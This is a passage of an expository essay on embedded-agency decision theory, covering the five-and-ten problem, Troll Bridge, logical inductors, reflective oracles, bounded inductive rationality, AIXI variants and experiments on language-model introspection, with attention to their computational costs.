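Replacing proofs with a logical inductor's prices brings the problem back in another form. Each day, the agent uses the prices to calculate its expected payoff conditional on taking $5 and conditional on taking $10, then takes the bill with the higher expected payoff. For the $10 bill, it divides the price of "the agent takes $10 and gets $10" by the price of "the agent takes $10", and multiplies by $10. If these prices are 0.1 cents and 1 cent, the expected payoff is $1, so the agent takes the $5.

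A better-informed trader can bet against this by buying ten shares of "the agent takes $10 and gets $10" for 1 cent in total and selling one share of "the agent takes $10" for 1 cent. If the agent takes the $10, the trader gains $9. But the agent takes the $5, so both sentences are false and the trader gains nothing. The pessimist on the other side of the bet loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day. If the pessimist starts with most of the money in the market, the agent can take $5 every day forever.

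The inductor correctly predicts that the agent will take the $5 and get $5, and the probability it assigns to the false claim "the agent takes $10 and gets nothing" tends to zero. But the probability of "the agent takes $10" also tends to zero, so the ratio of the two can be anything. In this simple case, the rules of the game imply that taking $10 yields $10, so we could fix the problem by assigning probability exactly 1 to every proved statement. That would not help an agent that has to learn its payoffs from experience.

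### What exploration repairs

The usual remedy for missing experience is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an action it doesn't think is best. Suppose the agent takes the $10 whenever the inductor's price for "the agent takes $10" falls below 1%, and does the same for the $5. Neither price can stay below 1%, because the agent would keep taking that action and proving the price wrong. The inductor also can't predict which days the agent will explore.

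Now bets on what follows from taking the $10 sometimes pay out. The pessimistic trader loses money whenever the agent explores, so its influence shrinks, and the agent comes to take the $10 on roughly 99% of days. But the agent must also try its worst options. An agent that makes millions of decisions and explores 1% of the time will eventually do something disastrous if any of its options is disastrous.

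Exploration also gives misleading evidence if the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's action. Suppose that, besides the bill, the agent receives $100 multiplied by the inductor's price for "the agent takes $5". An agent that takes the $5 on 99% of days gets $104 on those days. When it explores and takes the $10, the price is still 99%, so it gets $109. It learns that the $10 is better and switches. The price then falls to about 1%, and the agent gets $11 a day. If it now explores by taking the $5, it gets only $6, so it never switches back.

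This agent's data are accurate. On any given day the $10 bill is worth $5 more, and a philosopher who treats the prediction as already fixed would approve of the choice. But the data show what happens when the agent takes $5 unexpectedly, and the agent needs to know what would happen if it took $5 predictably.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a harder case. An agent gains 10 points if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays where it is. A troll blows up the bridge, at a cost of 10 points to the agent, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll does this if and only if the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs about the payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Let B be the statement "If the agent crosses, it loses 10 points."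 The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the axioms prove B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Its program allows this only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. The axioms have now proved two different payoffs for crossing, so they prove that the agent does not cross. They also prove that it does, because a proof can follow the program step by step. The axioms are therefore inconsistent.
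4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent loses 10 points. So if the axioms prove B, then B is true.
5. The axioms can reproduce steps 1 to 4. By Löb's theorem, they prove B.
6. The agent finds the proof of B and a proof that staying pays 0, so it stays.

An agent that acts only on proof has some excuse for not crossing, since it cannot prove its own axioms consistent. Demski objects less to this choice than to the agent's reasoning, because the agent is certain that crossing would cause an explosion when it should be unsure. Since the agent never crosses, B is also true in the logical sense, so the agent has no false belief to correct.

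An agent that uses probabilities also makes the wrong choice. Suppose it is certain of whatever the axioms prove and takes the action with the higher expected payoff, except that a chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the chicken rule made the agent cross. If the axioms prove B, crossing has an expected payoff of −10, so the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem therefore yields B again. The agent would refuse to cross even if it lost only a millionth of a point in an explosion and gained 10 from a safe crossing, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed.

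Random exploration also fails if the troll counts it as a bad reason for crossing. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, then find the argument from Löb's theorem and stop. The inductor's prices don't obey any version of Löb's theorem, but the inductor comes to accept what its theorem prover proves. An agent that learns from rewards without logical reasoning can avoid this. It might never start crossing if its only attempts are explorations that the troll punishes, but it will cross every time if it starts out optimistic enough.

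A commenter under the post found the agent's reasoning sane, because crossing would mean that it had proved itself consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player who sees a promising queen sacrifice should not reject it on the grounds that only bad players sacrifice queens and a bad player would bungle the next moves. The player has to work out where the move leads before judging whether it is foolish. This reply is more convincing for the probabilistic agent, which could accept a small risk and has no reason to expect an explosion apart from the circular proof. Demski allows that the problem may be too hard, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it. A troll that punishes people for their reasons is contrived, but the probabilistic agent is vulnerable to it because of the chicken rule, which the agent needs to avoid spurious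 proofs in the five-and-ten problem.

### Judging a policy by the rewards it brings

Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that an agent cannot simply maximise expected payoff by a logical inductor's prices, because the prices may be wrong about untaken actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, responded with a theory that never asks what an untaken action would have paid. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

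- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem, let $10 count as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the $10 bill and promises 1. Taking the $10 always yields exactly 1, so the hypothesis has no shortfall whether or not the agent tests it. The agent may therefore estimate less than 1 only finitely often. Since its estimates may not exceed its rewards on average, it has to take the $10 in nearly every round.

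An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or as much of that amount as it can afford. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round t. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, so none permanently loses the chance to bid, while the combined allowance per round shrinks to zero. The agent tests a hypothesis whenever that hypothesis wins the auction, so it needs no separate random testing step.

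Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a contrarian decision. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 if it does not. As with the contrarian machine, no exact prediction of the choice can be right if the agent uses it to pick the better option, but their agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time. Whenever it does, the other option offers 1, but only because the agent declines it. Standard theories of learning require an agent's regret about untaken options to vanish, which is impossible here unless the agent randomises and the rewards are set without knowledge of the result. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible to require vanishing regret of a rational agent, and they show that minimising regret can reduce the reward an agent receives.

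The theory does better than random exploration on some problems in which the agent's choice is predicted. If an option guarantees a certain reward because a predictor always foresees the choice, the agent learns to obtain that reward on average. But in the earlier example with the $100 bonus, choosing the $5 brings the bonus only if the inductor expects that choice, so the guarantee would apply only if the inductor could also foresee the agent's tests.

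These results hold in the limit and concern only the reward in the current round, so they do not guarantee that an agent survives a single fatal test. They also do not determine how such agents behave towards each other. When two of them play a game repeatedly, each receives on average at least what it could have guaranteed with a fixed action. They can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both players more than this minimum. In a prisoner's dilemma, they may learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round, or they may settle on something much worse.

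### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues describe embedded agents that predict their own actions and observations together and treat an action as evidence. To evaluate an action, such an agent supposes it has acted that way, updates its beliefs about everything else, and calculates its expected reward. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the orthodox alternative, an agent considers only what the action would cause.

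The two theories disagree when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks its copy will match its choice with probability s, cooperating is worth 3s on average and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s). Cooperating is therefore better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. On the causal view, the copy's choice is independent of the agent's own, so defecting always gains more.

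Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium for agents that reason in this way. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the world, including itself and how its choices correlate with those of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is a best response given the agents' actual similarities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if each has a grain of truth.

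The word "subjective" allows for beliefs that the agents never test. Two agents with nothing in common might each be convinced that the other is its copy. They would then both cooperate and predict correctly in every round. Either could get 5 by defecting, because the other would still cooperate, but neither tries it, since each expects to get only 1. Their mistake happens to benefit both of them. The opposite mistake is just as stable. Two real copies that think they are unrelated would defect forever, although both would do better if they knew they were copies. As with the dogmatic priors in matching pennies, a grain of truth does not correct beliefs about untaken actions.

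### Whether self-reference is to blame

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that neither problem is new. Game theorists call the choice among self-fulfilling predictions equilibrium selection, and it arises whenever drivers have to settle on one side of the road. Untaken actions are a case of missing data, which statisticians have studied extensively. A diner who always orders the same dish never learns about the rest of the menu, and no paradox is involved. A stranger who watched the agent take $5 every day would know no more about the $10 than the agent does, so the gap in the evidence can't be due to the agent's beliefs being about itself.

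The observer has the same gap, as the reply says, but only the agent's belief causes it. The observer could believe anything about the $10 bill without affecting what the agent takes. The agent takes the $5 because of what it believes about the $10, so its belief prevents it from getting the data that would refute that belief. There are several accurate predictions for a similar reason. Once the newspaper has published its forecast p, an outsider who keeps quiet has exactly one accurate probability to find, f(p), whereas the newspaper had three to choose from because f depends on its own forecast. More observations would help the outsider converge on f(p), but the newspaper could never use them to determine which of its accurate forecasts to publish.

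One can still object that a belief can influence its own evidence without being about oneself. The diner's low opinion of the fish, for example, also keeps her from trying it. This objection narrows the dispute, because exploration can correct such beliefs. If she orders the fish because of a coin toss, it tastes the same as if she had chosen it freely, so one trial can correct her opinion. The five-and-ten problem is of this kind when nobody predicts the agent's choices, and exploration solves it, although the agent makes some bad choices in the process.

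Random exploration stops working when the result depends on how the agent came to act. With the $100 bonus, choosing the $5 at random earns a different amount from choosing it predictably, and on Troll Bridge a random crossing is fatal while a reasoned one may be safe. Random trials then measure the wrong thing, however often the agent repeats them. The agent needs to know what would happen if its own reasoning led to a different action, but it has no observations of that, because its reasoning leads to the action it takes.

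## What the results cost and how far they reach bounded reasoners

The learning claim concerns predictors with limited computing time, but the theorems on logical induction measure time in days, and a day can take any finite number of computing steps. Reflective oracles are even further from practice because no program can compute one outright. How well the two constructions support the claim depends on how much computing they require and how soon their beliefs become accurate.

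### How long a logical inductor takes

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They give no running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices, but a rough count shows the scale. Suppose the trades on day 20 involve 20 sentences. MarketMaker may let the traders gain at most 2^−20 dollars, so it needs prices accurate to roughly 20 binary places, or six decimal places. There are about 2^400 lists of 20 prices at that precision, which is more than 10^120, and the algorithm searches them by brute force. Budgeter also has to check which combinations of truth values are still plausible, and the number of combinations doubles with every sentence the traders bet on.

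A better search might reduce the computation for each day, but the inductor may also need many days. The trader that buys underpriced theorems gains at least 5 cents on each share. If it is kth on the list, its copy with a budget of $1 can never be worth more than 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars, so it can buy at most 120 × 2^k shares. For k = 20, the inductor could make the same mistake about 126 million times before the guarantee ruled out another. A Bayesian predictor that gives the true hypothesis a weight of 2^−20 has a total extra error of at most 20 bits. Moving the trader one place down the list doubles the inductor's limit, while halving the hypothesis's weight adds one bit to the Bayesian limit.

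The inductor's limit is also on the number of purchases rather than days, so the inductor can keep making the same mistake while the trader waits for the prover to settle the last purchase.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor can have a general deadline that a program could calculate. Imagine a program that takes any sentence and any margin, and calculates a day after which the sentence's price will always be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether a sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

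1. Look for a proof of φ. If we find one, φ is a theorem.
2. Look for a margin, and a day after the deadline for that margin, on which the price of φ is too low. If we find them, φ is not a theorem.

One of the searches must succeed. If φ is a theorem, it has a proof. If φ is not a theorem, its price tends to a limit below 1, so the price will miss the deadline for a small enough margin. But no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem of arithmetic, for much the same reason that no program can decide for every program whether it halts. So the deadline cannot be computable.

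This obstacle arises even when the inductor isn't predicting itself, for example when φ states that some unrelated program halts. It limits learning about computations in general, so it is compatible with the idea that self-reference reduces to such learning. But it means a user who sees a low price can't generally tell whether the sentence is unprovable or the inductor needs more time.

The criterion also guarantees little about any particular day. An inductor remains an inductor if its prices change on finitely many days, so we could set all its prices to zero for the first trillion days and it would still meet the criterion. A proof that a system meets the criterion therefore gives its user no information about prices during the user's lifetime. Guarantees about early days have to come from a particular algorithm, as the limit of 120 × 2^k purchases does. Garrabrant and colleagues leave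 open how an inductor's computing time per day trades off against the number of days it needs.

### Oracles that a program can only approach

A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to it, even if we can't tell how close the current estimate is. For example, whether a given program halts is limit-computable. We answer "no" at first, run the program, and change the answer to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once, so it is eventually correct, but while it is still "no" we can't tell whether it is final.

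The first existence proof for reflective oracles left open whether any of them were limit-computable. According to Wyeth and colleagues, they seemed likely to fall outside the standard hierarchy for classifying uncomputable problems. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein then proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. With that oracle, the Thompson samplers that learn to play nearly best replies are limit-computable too.

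Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider this an underappreciated advantage. It gives reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI whose hypotheses are oracle machines, an anytime algorithm, which returns its current answer whenever it is stopped. Nobody has proved that ordinary AIXI has such an algorithm, and it may be harder to compute.

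However, an early estimate may have none of the properties that make the oracle useful. Let A_k be the kth estimate of the oracle. An ordinary program can calculate A_k, so a contrarian machine can too. The contrarian calculates the probability that A_k answers yes when asked whether the contrarian outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. It outputs 0 if the probability of a yes is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Its output is therefore certain, and A_k gives the wrong answer about it at least half the time. Later estimates will eventually be right about this machine, but each has its own contrarian. Only the limit is consistent about every machine that consults it, and no program ever reaches it.

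A logical inductor's limiting prices are also limit-computable, and its daily prices are the estimates. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices predict sequences of bits at least as well as Solomonoff's predictor, up to a constant factor. But the daily prices have guarantees too. For example, on every late enough day, the inductor's price for that day's liar sentence is close to the threshold. This makes logical induction the better model of a reasoner that has to use its beliefs before they are final.

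### Oracles with a time limit

The online post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why an oracle doesn't become easier to compute if it only has to be right about machines whose running time is polynomial in the length of their input. Let M be a machine that takes a number n and runs some very long program for n steps. If the program has finished, M gives its output. Otherwise, M queries the oracle for M's output on a number exponentially larger than n, which takes little time to write down. Each query allows exponentially more steps than the last, so the oracle would have to return the output of every program that halts, however long it takes.

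The post's remedy is to set one limit at the start, for example a million steps. The limit applies to the first machine, to every machine it asks about directly or indirectly, and to the length of every query. Only finitely many queries are short enough, so a program can work out consistent answers to them.

The resulting oracle still lets a machine get the result of a long calculation by doing only a few steps itself. The machine writes down its intermediate result and asks the oracle about another machine that continues from there in the same way. A calculation that needs only 50 bits of memory can run for about 10^15 steps before it repeats itself, yet a machine could get its result with one short query. This saves the machine time only because the oracle's own computing does not count against the limit.

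The post's author calls the results very preliminary, having worked on them for about two hours. A commenter thought the existence proof was not yet rigorous but expected it to work. If it does, a computable oracle can give consistent answers about machines that consult it, as long as all the machines have a common time limit. Finding those answers could still take a great deal of computation, because suitable answers to a finite collection of queries correspond to a Nash equilibrium, which can be hard to compute.

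### Why calibration can be expensive

Computer scientists study how hard it is to find equilibria using PPAD, the class of problems that can be efficiently converted into finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. These problems always have a solution, but no known method solves all of them in polynomial time, and most experts doubt that such a method exists, even one that uses random numbers. *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (2022) shows that finding approximate Kakutani fixed points, the finite relatives of the one behind reflective oracles, is among the hardest problems in this class.

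In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Elad Hazan and Sham Kakade connect this difficulty to forecasting. They show how to find an approximate equilibrium of any two-player game by using a forecaster that passes the continuous tests of weak calibration:

1. The forecaster announces a probability for every pair of moves that the two players might make.
2. Each player calculates its best replies to many slightly altered versions of the forecast and plays a random mixture of them. The mixture changes gradually with the forecast, whereas a single best reply could change abruptly.
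3. The forecaster sees the players' moves and makes a new forecast. This repeats for many rounds.
4. The procedure picks one round at random, moves its forecast to a nearby point on a grid, and returns the players' mixed replies to that forecast.

A calibrated forecast must usually be close to the play it causes, so the chosen forecast is probably an approximate fixed point, and the replies to it are nearly an equilibrium. The procedure succeeds more than half the time if the forecaster is accurate enough.

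If the forecaster's total computing time were polynomial in the number of outcomes and the required precision, this procedure would find equilibria in polynomial time. So if some PPAD problems can't be solved in polynomial time, as experts believe, no such forecaster exists.

The difficulty comes from the players' reaction to the forecast. A forecaster of a die with 10,000 sides could announce how often each side has come up, because her forecast doesn't affect the die. Two players with 100 moves each also have 10,000 possible outcomes. Working out their replies to any one forecast is easy, but finding a forecast that remains accurate once they have replied is hard. In this case, predicting outcomes that depend on the forecast takes more computation than predicting outcomes that don't. That is evidence against any version of the learning claim on which self-prediction always takes about as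 much computation as other prediction.

The result also limits how much anyone could improve MarketMaker. A fast, general way to find prices at which traders cannot profit would also give a fast way to make calibrated forecasts of many outcomes, so the brute-force search probably has no replacement that is fast in every case.

But Hazan and Kakade prove only that the worst cases are hard. For a single probability, a forecaster can find the fixed point in a few steps by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Many outcomes are manageable too if the forecast affects them only weakly. Suppose that changing the forecast by some amount always changes the true probabilities by at most half as much. If the forecaster repeatedly announces the probabilities that her last forecast produced, each round at least halves her distance from the fixed point, so ten rounds reduce it by a factor of about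 1,000. A reasoner whose beliefs about itself only mildly affect its behaviour might therefore predict itself with little computation, by ordinary correction of its errors.

### A reasoner that its surroundings can change

The costs so far arise even if the reasoner's program runs as intended. Wyeth and Hutter compare ordinary AIXI to a person playing a video game, watching the screen and pressing buttons from outside the game. AIXI is defined on the assumption that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. That assumption is unsafe for a robot, because its policy is stored in hardware that can overheat, wear out or be reprogrammed.

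Joint AIXI removes part of this separation, because it predicts its own actions along with its observations. In an environment that repeats each action back as the next observation, a person would soon notice the pattern, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of it. However long the pattern has held, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct observation will again fall below some fixed level less than 100%.

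The problem is related to hypotheses that may stop producing output, which make joint AIXI's probabilities add up to less than 1. If we rescale its predictions to add up to 1, it learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, but the question is open. Their negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the actions. No program can generate the harmful action sequences, and joint AIXI might never produce one by its own choices, so nobody knows whether it would learn in practice.

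Reflective AIXI avoids these problems because its own policy is among its hypotheses. But an agent can predict its own actions without a theory of the hardware that computes them. Suppose a robot's chip heats up when the robot thinks for a long time, and too much heat corrupts its memory. An agent with a reflective oracle could have a hypothesis in which its buttons stop working after a hot day, but the theorems about it assume that its original policy keeps choosing which buttons to press. A logical inductor's guarantees likewise concern only what its original program would compute.

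Neither kind of reasoner could decide to think less to protect the chip. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about", and an agent with a reflective oracle gets its answers without using any computation. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI's unlimited computing power as its main limitation. They find it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent that can already compute without limit would have no reason to want faster code.

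If a reasoner's own memory fails, the fault may also affect the beliefs it would use to detect the fault. A defender of the reduction might call this a hardware problem, since a reasoner also has to predict faults in other machines, but it can still use its own judgement to notice when another machine fails. More accurate learning before the failure could help the robot avoid the heat, but it would not remove the difficulty of detecting a fault in its own memory.

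In 2012, Orseau and Ring proposed a model in which the agent is just some bits in the memory of the machine that runs its world. Wyeth and Hutter say this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the environment, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

### What language models know about themselves

Large language models are trained predictors with limited computing time, so experiments on them give some evidence about whether such systems learn about themselves. But the models do not satisfy the theorems' assumptions. They have no reflective oracle, and nobody has shown that their probabilities are safe from exploitation by efficient traders.

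Researchers mostly test for privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that another model could not infer from the same evidence. A logical inductor has such access by design, because its traders can read its prices. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open-source models about grammar and word prediction. They found no evidence that a model's own internal probabilities predicted its answers better than those of a nearly identical model.

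*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test of whether models can judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. Four models wrote sentences at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, then judged whether the temperature had been low or high. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that the models that wrote the sentences were no more accurate than the others.

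*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews more favourable results. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Laine and colleagues found that several older models, including GPT-4, predicted their own outputs fairly well. But every model they tested was barely better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules it would follow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

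In these tests, a model's prediction does not affect the behaviour it predicts. The tests measure how much models have learned about themselves, but only a contrarian task would test whether a model can find a prediction that stays correct after the model reacts to it.
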